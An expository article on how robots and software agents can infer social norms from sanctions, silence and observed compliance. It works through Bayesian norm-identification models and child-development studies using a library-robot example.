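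To find the missing act, a learner has to look at customers who ordered, ate, paid and left without trouble, and check what else they did. If they all tipped, tipping is a good candidate. This takes more data than finding a prohibition, and it works only if the learner has seen some people comply.

A learner that searches only for prohibitions will also draw false conclusions from such cases. Customers pay before almost every shout about a tip, so paying would pass the threshold and become a candidate prohibition. For this reason, *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* recommends that a learner interested in both kinds of norm look for obligations first. In the library, a librarian may call after a departing reader who forgot to hand in his locker key. A robot that considered only prohibitions might conclude that readers are not allowed to leave.

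Deadlines add to the difficulty. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, define a prohibition by a set of actions and a forbidden effect, so a violation happens when someone brings about that effect. They define an obligation by a triggering condition, a required result and a time limit. In one of their examples, an agent whose job is cleaning must clean a river within 20 steps of finding it more than 30% polluted. The violation occurs only when the time runs out, and by then the agent may be doing something unrelated, such as picking apples.

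### When the sanction comes late

The window method assumes that disapproval follows an offence quickly. Savarimuthu and colleagues give the counterexample of a speeding fine that arrives a couple of days later, when the window contains whatever the driver was doing as the letter came. Similarly, a reader might report a phone call to the front desk in the afternoon, and a librarian might suspend the caller's card the next morning while he is returning a book. A robot that looked only at the caller's last three acts would have reason to suspect that returning books is forbidden.

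A longer window includes the real offence again, but also many innocent acts. With three kinds of act, there are 39 possible sequences of up to three acts and 88,572 of up to ten. The learner can skip most of these because it extends only the sequences that pass the threshold, but it can't skip the common acts. If the window covers a whole day, nearly everyone the librarians reprimand will have walked in, sat down and opened a book.

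Savarimuthu and colleagues suggest storing only key events, so that the same amount of memory covers a longer period. But a learner has to decide which events are key before it knows the rules. They also argue that most social norms bring immediate sanctions. That is plausible for frowns and sharp words, but much less so for complaints and formal penalties. Formal penalties do often come with an explanation, though. A speeding notice usually gives the offence, the place and the time, so its recipient doesn't have to search her memory for the cause.

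### What people infer from an angry group

People face the same problem when they see a group react badly to something. *A cross-cultural study on emotion expression and the learning of social norms* (Hareli, Kafetsios and Hess, 2015) tested how well they solve it by repeating a 2013 experiment by Hareli and others. In the original experiment, participants inferred a group's norm more successfully when the group responded with anger than when it responded with sadness or no emotion.

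The later study had 1,135 participants in Germany, Greece, Israel and the United States. They imagined that a charitable order had invited them to its traditional tea ceremony, and saw three photographs for eight seconds each. In the first two, different members of the group drank tea while the others watched calmly. Both drinkers held the cup the same way, for example with two hands. In the third, another member held it differently, for example with one hand, and the onlookers looked angry, sad or neutral. Participants then described how someone who wanted to fit in should behave. They also rated, from 0 to 6, to what extent the group thought the last drinker had broken a norm.

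The average rating was 3.8 when the onlookers were angry, 3.2 when they were sad and 2.2 when they were neutral. Only about 48% of the German participants could describe the norm, compared with 30% in Israel, 29% in the United States and 15% in Greece. These percentages include participants who saw sad or neutral onlookers, but they are still low for a task in which the only difference that mattered was how the cup was held. A robot in a busy reading room would have to work out which of many more acts had caused the reaction.

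The angrier participants thought the onlookers were, the more likely they were to believe that someone had broken a norm and to describe it correctly. Perceived sadness predicted the belief but not the correct description. Hareli and colleagues explain this difference by what causes each emotion. People feel sad when something undesirable happens, but they feel angry when it also conflicts with their idea of how others should behave. People who see the emotion can infer its cause, so anger seems to prompt them to look for an offence.

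An unusual act is also easier to pick out. Participants described the norm correctly 40% of the time when the group's custom was to use both hands, which is unusual in all four countries, and 21% of the time when it was to use one. Which custom the group had made a clear difference only when the onlookers were sad or neutral.

The results also differed between countries. Greek participants took sadness as a sign of a violation as readily as anger, while participants elsewhere gave anger more weight. A robot that learned in Berlin how strongly an angry face suggests a violation could therefore misjudge people's expressions in Crete.

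Other emotions may help narrow down what kind of norm was broken. *Emotions as guardians of group norms* links anger to norms of autonomy and disgust to norms of purity. In a library, readers might be angry with someone who takes another person's seat and disgusted by someone who clips his toenails at the desk. The target's own reaction is also informative. *Shame broadcasts social norms* (Schaumberg and Skowronek, 2022) found that observers treat a person's shame as a particularly strong signal of a norm and adjust their own behaviour to fit. If the man with the sandwich looks ashamed and reaches for his phone to end the call, the robot has a good clue that the call was the offence.

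### How far the rule extends

Suppose the robot has now established that the librarian objected to phone calls. She might be enforcing a narrow rule against calls or a broad rule against all talking. Every reprimanded call breaks both rules, but a series of reprimands only for calls is still evidence for the narrow one. If the rule covered all talking, it would be odd for every offender to be on the phone.

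Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, apply this reasoning to moral rules. It is known as the size principle, and psychologists had already used it to explain how people learn the meanings of words. For *n* examples that all fit a rule, it gives:

**probability of the examples if the rule holds = (1 / size of the rule)ⁿ**

The size of a rule is the number of different things that would violate it. If any example falls outside the rule, the probability is zero.

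In the library example, suppose the broad rule forbids four equally common kinds of talking: phone calls, conversations, dictation and reading aloud. The narrow rule forbids only phone calls. The probability that a given violation is a call is one quarter under the broad rule and 1 under the narrow rule, so each reprimanded call has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of the narrow rule. Because libraries tend to be quiet places, suppose also that the robot's prior makes the broad rule four times as likely as the narrow one.

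| Reprimanded calls so far | Odds of narrow rule to broad rule | Probability of the narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 16 to 1 | 94% |

After three calls, the robot can be fairly confident that conversation is allowed. If the librarian then reprimands two readers for chatting, the probability of the narrow rule falls to zero, assuming a single rule explains all her reprimands.

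This calculation makes the strong assumption that the examples are drawn at random from all violations of the rule, with each kind of violation equally likely. In a real library, phone calls might make up 90% of all talking, because few people dictate letters or read aloud there. Each reprimanded call would then have a likelihood ratio of only 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1, and three of them would raise the probability of the narrow rule from 20% to 26%.

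The assumption fails completely if the robot produces the examples itself. If it makes three calls and gets three reprimands, both rules predict those reprimands equally well, and the likelihood ratio is 1 however many calls it makes. The offences were all calls because the robot chose to phone. It would learn more by watching what happens when readers chat.

Researchers have not settled how closely people follow the size principle. In *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, Peterson et al. (2017) say the case for treating it as a general law of human thinking is far from conclusive. Some of the evidence on rules concerns parochial norms, which apply only to members of a particular group. Experiments and computational analyses by Partington, Nichols and Kushnir indicate that people can learn such norms by ordinary statistical inference, without any deep-rooted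 tribal bias. If the library staff have reprimanded a dozen visitors for phoning but never a colleague, a newcomer could reasonably infer that the rule applies only to visitors.

Prior expectations also matter, especially after a single example. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) discusses research in which participants learned of one violation, where somebody had intentionally caused an outcome. From this one case, they inferred that the rule forbade causing the outcome but not allowing it to happen. Similarly, someone who sees a librarian reprimand a reader for making a phone call would assume that readers may not make calls, but not that they have to stop others from doing so.

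One example shifts the odds only modestly under the size principle, so the principle alone probably can't explain such a quick conclusion. An innate bias could explain it, but Ayars and Nichols suggest that people generalize from the rules they have already met. Most of those rules forbid doing something rather than allowing it to happen, so people expect the next rule to be of the same kind. A robot could learn to expect this in the same way.

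### What the words of a reprimand add

A librarian might say "stop", "not in here" or "people are reading" to a reader who is talking on the phone. Each has different implications for what the robot may do later.

| Later situation | After "stop" | After "not in here" | After "people are reading" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoning in an empty corridor | Unclear | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| Phoning in the reading room after closing time | Unclear | Probably forbidden | Probably allowed |
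| Chatting loudly in the reading room | Unclear | Unclear | Probably forbidden |
| Sending a silent text message in the reading room | Unclear | Unclear | Probably allowed |

The robot can infer from "Stop" only that the offence is still going on. This rules out anything the reader has already finished doing, but if he is still on the phone and still eating his sandwich, the robot can't tell which one the librarian objects to. It should therefore keep watching. If he hangs up and carries on eating, and the librarian walks away satisfied, she must have been objecting to the call.

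"Not in here" suggests that the ban is limited to a particular place. Suppose the robot thinks the ban is equally likely to cover only the reading room or the whole building. If librarians use these words in 40% of reprimands for a ban on one room, but in only 5% of reprimands for a ban on the whole building, the likelihood ratio is 8 and the probability of the one-room rule rises from 50% to 89%. Some doubt remains because "here" is vague, and a librarian standing by the main entrance might well mean the whole building.

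"People are reading" is a reason, and the robot can use it to judge acts it has never seen anyone perform. If the rule exists to protect readers' concentration, it should also cover music and squeaky wheels, but not a call after everybody has gone home. But the robot can draw these conclusions only if it knows what disturbs readers. It also has to allow for reasons the librarian didn't mention. The library might also forbid calls after closing time, for instance because the cleaners have complained about them.

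The form of a reprimand matters as well as its content. Someone might give a command like "Stop" or "Go outside" just because she wants quiet, whereas "We don't make calls in here" presents the objection as a shared rule. Developmental psychologists use this distinction to study when children begin to understand norms.

### What children's protests show

Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, taught invented games to two- and three-year-olds. In a game called "daxing", players used a wooden bat to push a block along a board and into a gutter. The adult demonstrating it also tipped the board so that the block slid into the gutter, and treated this as an accidental mistake. A puppet called Max then said he was going to dax, and tipped the board. For comparison, the adult sometimes presented pushing and tipping as equally good, without naming either, before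 Max tipped the board.

The researchers counted a protest as normative if the child used the language of rules, as in "It does not go like this!" They counted commands such as "Take the stick!" separately, because a child might just want to see the stick used. Three-year-olds made more normative protests when tipping the board was a mistake than when it was an acceptable option. Two-year-olds showed a clear difference only when the researchers added commands to the count. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2019) also note that younger children mostly use commands, and take this as a sign that these children do not yet understand norms as impersonal.

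A second experiment tested whether three-year-olds understood the limits of a rule. The children first built with some blocks, then learned a game with different rules for the same blocks. Max said either that he would join the game or that he would rather build, and in both cases he then built something. The children protested much more when he had said he would join the game, so they had evidently not concluded that building was wrong in general.

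*Young children's understanding of the context-relativity of normative rules in conventional games* (Rakoczy, Brosche and colleagues, 2009) tied the rules to a place. Familiar objects had their usual use at one location and a special role in a game at another. Children treated the rule as applying at only one of the two locations. A robot told "not in here" by a librarian likewise has to understand that the rule applies in the library and not everywhere.

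These children had learned the rules mainly from demonstrations. *From imitation to implementation* reports an experiment on what a reprimand adds. All 120 two- and three-year-olds saw an adult demonstrate an action, and some also saw the adult enforce the norm when someone broke it. Those who saw the enforcement protested more when someone later did what the adult had objected to, whether the adult had corrected them or somebody else.

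Two-year-olds protested only against the act that the adult had reprimanded, as if the rule banned just that act. Three-year-olds also protested against a new act that didn't fit the norm, as if the rule banned every way except the one demonstrated. The size principle would favour the narrower ban if the reprimand were the only evidence, but a demonstration of the right way to do something can justify the broader one.

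It is unclear how far the findings about games apply to other norms. The rules of a game define it, so someone who tips the board is arguably not daxing at all. A child who tells Max that it does not go like this may therefore be explaining how to play rather than expressing disapproval. A library's rule against phone calls is different, because someone who breaks it is still using the library.

Children can also infer too much. Schmidt and colleagues describe three-year-olds as having a "promiscuous" tendency to see norms in single intentional acts. A robot with the same tendency would give up many harmless activities. Reprimands would seldom correct this, because nobody reprimands a robot for not doing something optional.

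## Bayesian inference from sanctioned and unsanctioned violations

Suppose a reader answers her phone at her desk and nobody objects. The window method would ignore this event. But if the library forbade calls and its staff usually enforced the ban, somebody would probably have said something, so the silence is evidence against a ban. Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016) built this reasoning into a model in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*. A learner using the model revises its odds that a norm exists after sanctioned violations, unsanctioned violations and compliant behaviour.

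The four researchers had previously taken opposite approaches to the problem. Stephen Cranefield and Tony Savarimuthu had helped to develop the window method, which works only if people break rules and others sanction them. Nir Oren and Felipe Meneguzzi had designed a program that learns from observing people obey. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2013) describes how the program infers each person's goal, lists the other ways of achieving it, and looks for options that nobody ever takes. If travellers from Aberdeen to Paris could change planes in London but never do, it adds a ban on London to its list of possible norms. In the basic version, however, a single traveller who does go through London removes that ban from the list permanently. In the 2016 model, a violation only lowers a norm's odds, and later evidence can raise them again.

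### Candidate norms and the alternative of no norm

The model represents the world as a graph. Its points, or nodes, are situations, such as "reading at a desk" or "on the phone in the stairwell", and its arrows are actions that lead from one situation to another. A plan is a path through the graph towards a goal. Cranefield and colleagues consider six types of norm, all of which concern the nodes that a path must include or avoid.

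| Norm type | Example in the library | When a reader violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Always visit X | Every visit must include the front desk | On leaving without having been there |
| Never visit X | Nobody may phone from a desk | On answering a phone there |
| After C, go straight to X | From the rare-books room, go straight to the bag check | On going anywhere else first |
| After C, do not go straight to X | Do not go straight from the café to the rare-books room | On walking directly in |
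| After C, visit X at some point | Anyone who takes a locker key must hand it in | On leaving with the key |
| After C, never visit X | Anyone who has checked out for the day may not return to the reading room | On going back in |

The learner lists every possible norm of these types before it starts observing, so it only has to check whether each path satisfied the obligations on the list. It doesn't have to search for a missing act when somebody breaks one, as it would after a waiter's complaint about a tip. The drawback is that the list gets long. In the researchers' test it contained 1,932 candidates, of which seven were true.

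Cranefield and colleagues calculate the odds of each candidate norm relative to the null hypothesis that there are no norms. They use odds because they can't easily give each norm its own probability. That would require a list of hypotheses of which exactly one is true, but several norms can hold at once, and two differently worded norms can be equivalent. For example, if the only ways from the café to the exit are through the lobby and through the courtyard, banning the lobby has the same effect as requiring people to use the courtyard.

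The learner therefore updates each candidate norm separately. It multiplies the norm's odds by a likelihood ratio that compares that norm with no norms at all.

Each candidate norm starts with odds of 0.5, so it is half as probable as there being no norms. The exact number matters little because the learner then ranks the candidates against each other.

### How the learner scores sanctions and silence

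An observation is a path together with a record of the steps at which somebody sanctioned the person. To score it, the learner needs three probabilities. In their experiments, Cranefield and colleagues set the chance that somebody notices a violation at 0.99 and the chance that they then sanction it at 0.99, so the enforcement rate, which is the product of the two, is about 0.98. They set the chance of non-normative punishment at 0.01 for every step, whatever the person is doing.

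These settings give a probability for each of four cases:

| | Somebody sanctions the step | Nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| The step violates the norm | 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.9801 = 0.980 | 0.99 × (1 − 0.9801) = 0.0197 |
| The step does not violate it | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The top left cell is a sum because a violator can be punished for two reasons. There is a 1% chance of punishment unrelated to the norm, and in the other 99% of cases there is a 98% chance of enforcement.

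If there are no norms, no step is a violation and the bottom row always applies. Dividing the top row by the bottom row gives the likelihood ratios. A sanctioned violation multiplies a norm's odds by 0.980 / 0.01, or about 98. An unsanctioned violation multiplies them by 0.0197 / 0.99, or about 1/50. A step that complies with the norm leaves its odds unchanged, with or without a sanction, because the probability of a sanction is then the same under the norm as under the null hypothesis.

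Suppose the reader in the library unwraps his sandwich and nobody reacts, but when he answers his phone, a librarian tells him to stop. The odds of a ban on phone calls rise from 0.5 to 49, and the odds of a ban on eating fall from 0.5 to 0.01. After this one visit, the odds of a ban on calls are about 4,900 times the odds of a ban on eating, because both the librarian's objection to the call and her silence about the sandwich are evidence. The window method would have kept both acts as candidates until the learner had seen more cases or asked a neighbour.

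A lack of objection can also offset the evidence from a sanction. If another reader takes a call the next day and nobody objects, the odds of a ban on calls fall from 49 to just under 1. The order of the two calls doesn't affect this result. If a librarian had objected to both calls, the odds would have risen to about 4,800.

### What else the person could have done

The learner gets separate evidence from the plan that a person chose. Cranefield and colleagues assume a simple way of choosing. The person lists every plan that would achieve the goal, then decides whether to respect the norm. Those who respect it choose at random among the plans that comply with it, and those who don't choose at random among all of them. If *c* is the proportion of people who respect norms, then:

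**probability of a path if the norm holds = *c* × (share of compliant plans that contain the path) + (1 − *c*) × (share of all plans that contain it)**

If there are no norms, the probability is just the share of all plans that contain the path.

Suppose a reader whose phone rings can answer it at her desk, in the stairwell, in the lobby or outside. If there are no norms, she chooses each place with probability 0.25. If calls at desks are banned and 99% of readers respect norms, she goes to the stairwell with probability 0.99 × 1/3 + 0.01 × 1/4, or about 0.33, so going there has a likelihood ratio of 1.33 in favour of the ban. She answers at her desk with probability 0.01 × 1/4, so answering there has a likelihood ratio of 0.01.

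The learner multiplies the odds by two likelihood ratios, one for the plan and one for the sanction or its absence. The combined effect depends heavily on how many people ignore norms.

| What the reader does | Effect on the odds of a ban if 1% ignore norms | Effect if 30% ignore norms |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at her desk and gets told off | × 0.98 | × 29 |
| Answers at her desk and nobody objects | ÷ 5,000 | ÷ 170 |
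| Takes the call somewhere else | × 1.33 | × 1.23 |

In the top row, where nearly everybody respects norms, a reprimand for a phone call barely changes the odds of a ban, because a reprimanded call at a desk is about equally rare with or without one. If there is a ban, only 1 reader in 400 answers at her desk, and almost all of them get told off. If there is no ban, 1 reader in 4 does so, and 1 in 100 of those gets told off for no good reason, which again makes 1 in 400. The reprimand is evidence for a ban, but the call itself is about equally strong evidence against one, since people would rarely break it. When 30% of readers ignore norms, a call is less surprising under a ban, so a reprimanded call raises the odds of a ban much more.

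Compliance is weaker evidence, but there is usually more of it. Ten readers who leave their desks to take calls would raise the odds of a ban from 0.5 to nearly 9. If all ten went to the stairwell, the odds of a duty to use the stairwell would rise far more, by a factor of about 4 per reader, because that duty leaves only one compliant plan. This is the size principle again, applied to what people may do instead of what they may not. But a single reader who took a call in the lobby would cut the odds of the duty by a factor of 100.

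The reliability of the plan-based evidence depends on how well the learner knows people's options. If readers go to the stairwell because the signal is better there, the learner will wrongly infer that they are obeying a norm. The model can account for this by weighting some plans more heavily than others, but Cranefield and colleagues weighted all plans equally in their examples.

### Tests in a simulated society

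To test the model, Cranefield and colleagues generated a random graph of 35 nodes and simulated travellers who knew the seven true norms. The learner watched the travellers, ranked all candidate norms by their odds, and acted on a fixed number of the top-ranked norms, even if some had worse odds than the null hypothesis. Under this cautious policy, the learner may avoid things that are allowed. The researchers repeated each experiment 50 times and averaged the results.

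They measured the learner's behaviour rather than checking whether it had found the right norms word for word, because different norms can have the same effect. Precision was the share of plans acceptable to the learner that complied with the true norms. Recall was the share of compliant plans that the learner would accept. A library robot with low precision would go on making phone calls in the reading room, and one with low recall would give up harmless activities.

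Both measures rose quickly over the first ten observations and slowly after that. When 1% of travellers' choices ignored the norms, sanctions made a modest difference. At 30% their effect was larger, which fits the arithmetic in the phone-call example. Precision improved but recall fell, and Cranefield and colleagues suggest that some non-normative punishments may have led the learner to rule out acceptable plans. Varying the number of true norms from one to seven had no clear effect.

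They then compared the model with the two older methods. The table shows precision and recall, in that order, after 20 observations.

| Choices that ignored the norms | Bayesian model | Data mining (the window method) | Plan recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65% / 96% | 45% / 5% | 0% / 0% |
| 30% | 67% / 85% | 5% / 1% | 0% / 0% |
| 60% | 62% / 81% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| 100% | 57% / 74% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

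The bottom row is the most impressive, because the routes of travellers who always ignore the norms reveal nothing about those norms. The learner had to rely on who was punished and who wasn't, and it still accepted about three quarters of the truly acceptable plans.

The precision figures are less encouraging, since even after 20 observations, about a third of the plans the learner would accept broke a norm. At the 1% rate, precision was already 63% after a single observation and barely improved, while recall rose from 43% to 96%. Watching longer therefore mostly helped the learner drop bans that didn't exist. A robot that has to treat prohibitions as constraints would need to accept fewer plans that break norms.

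It is also hard to know how much the older methods' collapse means. Cranefield and colleagues say it happened because those methods infer many more norms and so restrict the learner too much. That fits plan recognition, which inferred about 25 norms at the 30% rate. But data mining inferred about 16, slightly fewer than the Bayesian learner's 18. It must have done badly because of which norms it picked, since one mistaken ban on a place that every route passes through rules out every route.

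The researchers acknowledge that they drew the true norms from their own model's list of six types, which the older methods were not designed to express, but they think the comparison is still valid because it measures behaviour instead of wording. Their learner only observes, whereas the method in *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* ends by asking a neighbour to confirm each candidate norm. The comparison may also rest on fewer runs than they report, because some averages, such as 17.95 norms, are possible with 20 runs but not with 50.

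### What the model takes for granted

With an enforcement rate of 98%, silence after a violation is almost as informative as a reprimand, but few real communities are so strict. If people sanctioned fewer than about 46% of the violations of a genuine norm and the learner kept these settings, the sanction evidence from each violation would on average make it less sure of the norm. A learner that knew the true enforcement rate could correct for this, but Cranefield and colleagues' learner is given the rates in advance and doesn't estimate them.

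Like the window method, the model goes wrong when a sanction comes late. The reader may have hung up and started packing his bag by the time the librarian speaks. The learner then records the call as unsanctioned, which divides the odds of a ban on calls by 50, and the packing as sanctioned, which multiplies the odds of a ban on packing by 98. To fix this, the learner would have to consider every way of matching the sanctions it has seen with earlier violations, which Cranefield and colleagues note would need a more complex calculation.

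Scoring one norm at a time can also lend support to redundant norms. A reprimand for a phone call raises the odds of every candidate norm that the call violates, including a ban on calls at desks and a ban on calls made after a visit to the café. The general ban explains the reprimand without the narrower one, but the learner doesn't account for this because it compares each norm only with the null hypothesis. Cranefield and colleagues also did not test norms that conflict with each other.

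Finally, the model treats non-normative punishment as random noise that occurs with the same small probability at every step. Real people's dislikes are more consistent. If a librarian who can't stand humming scolded three readers for it in a week, the learner would put the odds at about 470,000 to 1 in favor of a ban on humming. Cranefield and colleagues suggest giving less weight to people who often sanction trustworthy members of the community. A learner that used Tan and Ong's model, which includes the bystander's own wishes, could attribute a sanction to personal taste.

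### Norms in a year of world news

*Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database* (Murali, Patnaik and Cranefield, 2020) applied the approach to real behaviour instead of simulated travellers, who follow whatever norms the researchers give them. GDELT is a public database of events that computers extract from news reports, with entries such as one government consulting, threatening or criticising another.

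The researchers took one year of events between pairs of governments, from June 2018 to June 2019. They linked events that appeared in the same news report, then split the linked events by country pair and sorted them by date. Their first attempt produced some sequences of about 20,000 events, partly because a few famous events appeared as background in many unrelated stories. After correcting for this, they had 513,906 sequences, none longer than 161 events.

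They had to change the model in two main ways. Nobody has a list of the plans governments choose from, so in place of one they used a statistical program that predicts each event from the events before it, much as a language model predicts the next word. The program estimates how probable a sequence of events is if there are no norms. To estimate how probable the sequence is if countries comply with a duty to consult each other, for example, they used a version trained only on sequences in which consultation occurs.

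They also estimated the rates of compliance and sanctioning from the data, separately for each candidate norm. They counted expressing disapproval, rejecting something and reducing relations as sanctions. They left out threats and attacks because they considered these more likely to be subject to norms than to enforce them.

Of 1,640 candidates, 173 came out more probable than the null hypothesis. The highest-ranked was a duty to consult the other country. Governments complied with it in about 23% of cases, and only about 1% of violations drew a sanction. They complied with the second, a duty to consult a country that has consulted you, about 50% of the time, and about 2% of violations drew a sanction. The third was a duty to say that you intend to cooperate, which governments fulfilled only 3% of the time and almost never enforced.

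To check the result, Murali and colleagues used the prediction program to generate 58 artificial datasets that contained no norms. Adding the duty to consult improved the model's fit to the real data but not to any of the artificial datasets, so the program alone cannot fully explain the pattern in the real data.

The better fit does not show that the pattern is a norm, because adding a habit to the model could improve its fit in the same way. The researchers acknowledge this problem and distinguish normal behaviour from normative behaviour. They think there is some reason to regard their findings as normative, because violations of all the inferred norms drew some sanctions, but they want social scientists to check. The sanctions are weak support, since governments criticise each other for many reasons and the method does not establish that any criticism was about a failure to consult. Governments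 also ignore the supposed duty to consult 97% of the time, with hardly any complaints, so consulting looks more like an occasional courtesy.

The study also found few norms about what governments may not do. Only 16 of the 173 norms were prohibitions, and all 16 applied only after some other event had taken place.

### Searching without a fixed list

A learner that has to list every candidate in advance can't consider norms of unlimited complexity. Cranefield and Dhiman (2021) removed this restriction in *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling*. They gave the learner a grammar, a set of rules for building norms out of smaller parts, in which every part has a probability. Half of the initial probability goes to there being no norm, and simple, general norms get more of the rest than complicated ones. The learner then searches as follows:

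1. It generates a norm at random from the grammar.
2. It picks a part of that norm at random and replaces it with a newly generated part.
3. It compares the old and new norms by how probable they were to begin with and how well they explain the observations, and decides whether to switch. It usually moves to a better norm and sometimes to a worse one, so that it doesn't get stuck.
4. It repeats the second and third steps thousands of times. If the search runs for long enough, it spends the most time on the most probable norms.

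In the main experiment, the learner watched simulated robot arms move coloured blocks between three zones. Under the true norm, a robot that put a red block in zone 1 had to put the next block in zone 2, except that square blocks could go in zone 3. Nobody sanctioned the robots, so the learner could infer the norm only from their movements.

When robots ignored the norm in at most 25% of runs, the learner could identify it, or an equivalent norm, as the most probable explanation. At higher rates "no norm" sometimes scored better, which is reasonable when behaviour barely reflects the norm. When the learner adopted the norm its search had visited most often, its precision was between 77% and 98% and its recall between 88% and 98%. The method therefore found good candidates, but its separate searches diverged as they ran, so the time spent on each candidate is not a reliable measure of that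 candidate's probability.

Cranefield and Dhiman also ran their method on the 2016 travel task, which they describe as using a tree, a graph whose branches never rejoin. When 1% of choices ignored the norms, the new method had slightly better precision and worse recall than the original model. When 30% did, its precision was about 7% lower and its recall about 5% lower. An open-ended search seems to have no advantage when a short list of simple norms includes the right ones.

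### Learning from temptation alone

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also leave sanctions out, and rely on people's restraint when a norm stands between them and something they want. Their learner assumes that everyone else knows the norms, mostly follows them and otherwise pursues their own interests. It uses planning to work out how valuable each action would be to another agent, first without a given norm and then with the cost of violating it included. Actions with higher values are exponentially more probable:

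**probability of an action ∝ exp(value of the action)**

In an invented example, an agent passes a ripe apple on somebody else's land. Without a norm, taking it is worth 1 and walking past is worth 0, so the probability of walking past is about 27%. If a norm against taking the apple lowers the value of taking it to −1, that probability rises to about 73%. Each time an agent leaves such an apple alone, the odds that the norm exists rise by a factor of 2.7, and each time an agent takes one, they fall by the same factor. An agent that walks past bare ground provides no evidence, because it had nothing to gain by stopping.

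Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested this in a simulated world where agents eat apples and a polluted river slows the apples' growth. Three experienced agents followed five norms, including bans on taking apples from other agents' land and on picking too many where apples are scarce. A newcomer considered 68 candidate norms and became confident of most of the five within 300 steps of watching the others. Trial-and-error methods that learn habits instead of explicit rules have needed millions of steps.

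The newcomer had trouble learning that a farmer must pay the cleaner, and ended with a confidence of only 0.4 that this duty existed. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed, and the newcomer took these failures as a sign that there was no such duty. If somebody had complained about the missed payments, the newcomer would have had a reason to think otherwise.

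The newcomer also came to believe in many norms that nobody held. By the end it had found 83% of the true norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it was confident of were true. This precision was 6% when there was only one true norm. Precision fell the longer the newcomer watched.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan found two main reasons the newcomer learned false norms. Some false norms described situations that never came up. For instance, the newcomer concluded that agents must not move when more than 55% of the river is dirty, because the agents had kept the river cleaner than that. Other false norms overlapped with true ones. Much of the evidence for a rule about rivers more than 30% dirty also fits a rule about rivers more than 40% dirty. The newcomer updated each norm separately, so it couldn't discount evidence for one norm that another already explained. The 2016 model has the same weakness.

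Agents that learn from this kind of evidence can preserve a prohibition after everyone who first knew it has gone. In another experiment, six agents died one by one and newcomers replaced them. A ban on picking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but duties did not reliably survive even when agents lived for 600. A newcomer could learn the ban from all five other agents, but could learn the duties of its own role only from the one older agent with that role. Every ten steps, agents also reconsidered which norms to follow, and they often abandoned a duty halfway through.

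Learners can create norms by watching each other. In one experiment, three agents that started with no norms tried out possible ones, took each other's compliance as evidence, and came to agree on a shared set. Many of these norms served no purpose. No agent ever objected to anything, so their agreement shows that they had learned to expect the same behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that a breach would have bothered anyone.

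In *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare*, Li, Petruchik and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent such pointless norms. They let simulated medical agents test tentative norms in practice and made the agents' beliefs change more smoothly. The agents learned two real clinical protocols from a list that also contained 30 decoys, and did not become confident in any decoy.

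Language-model agents seem to have the opposite difficulty. In tests reported in *NormGym* (2026), their beliefs about norms improved most after they broke a norm themselves, and hardly at all after they watched others comply.

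## Inferring the punisher's motives together with the rule

A librarian suspends a reader's card after he takes a phone call. The library robot could conclude that the call broke a serious rule, or that the librarian dislikes this reader. Cranefield and colleagues' model can't properly account for the second explanation, because it treats all non-normative punishment as random, occurring at a small fixed rate.

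People judge the punisher as well as the act. In *What people learn from punishment*, Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) built a formal model of these judgments and tested it in four experiments. In their terms, the authority is an enforcer who can choose whether and how severely to punish, and the observer is the learner. The observer starts out unsure about both the act and the authority, and each punishment can change both beliefs at once.

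Their opening example is the campus protests of spring 2024. When university leaders broke up a protest and suspended the students, some observers thought the response was proportionate and concluded that the protest had violated campus norms. Others thought it was harsh and concluded that the leaders were biased against the students' position, and did not infer that the protest had violated any norm. Observers were just as divided when leaders chose not to punish.

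### Two kinds of librarian

An example with made-up numbers shows how the two beliefs affect each other. Suppose every librarian is either just or hostile. A just librarian punishes a wrong act 80% of the time and a harmless one 10% of the time. A hostile librarian punishes either kind of act 70% of the time. The robot begins with no idea whether phone calls are wrong, so it gives that a probability of 50%.

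If the robot is 90% sure that the librarian is just, the chance that she punishes a call is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.79 if calls are wrong, and 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.16 if they are harmless. If the robot is only 30% sure, the chances are 0.73 and 0.52, so a punishment is much weaker evidence that calls are wrong.

| Belief that she is just | Chance of punishment if calls are wrong | Chance if they are harmless | Likelihood ratio | Belief that calls are wrong after one punishment |
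|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.79 | 0.16 | 4.9 | 83% |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.52 | 1.4 | 58% |

When the librarian does nothing, the robot also learns less if it distrusts her. After she ignores a call, its belief that calls are wrong falls to 20% if it was 90% sure of her, but only to 36% if it was 30% sure.

Its opinion of the librarian also changes, in a way that depends on what it already thinks of phone calls. Suppose it starts out 50% sure that she is just. If it is 95% sure that calls are wrong, one punishment raises that 50% only to 52%. If it is 95% sure that calls are harmless, the same punishment lowers it to 16%.

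Repeated punishments from the same person add little evidence. If the librarian whom the robot trusts at 30% punishes four calls instead of one, the robot's belief that calls are wrong rises only from 58% to 63%. But if four different librarians, each trusted at 30%, punish one call each, it rises to 80%. One hostile librarian could easily explain all four punishments in the first case, but the second case would require four hostile librarians. A model with a fixed noise rate treats both cases the same. After three scoldings for humming, that model put the odds of a ban at about 470,000 to 1, whereas in the two-type example, three scoldings from a librarian whom the robot trusts at 90% raise the odds only to about 14 to 1.

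### What the authority weighs

Real enforcers' motives vary by degree, so Radkani and colleagues model them as continuous. In their approach, called inverse planning, the observer has a rough theory of how an authority's response depends on its motives and on how wrong the act was. The observer then works backwards from the response to the motives and wrongness that probably produced it.

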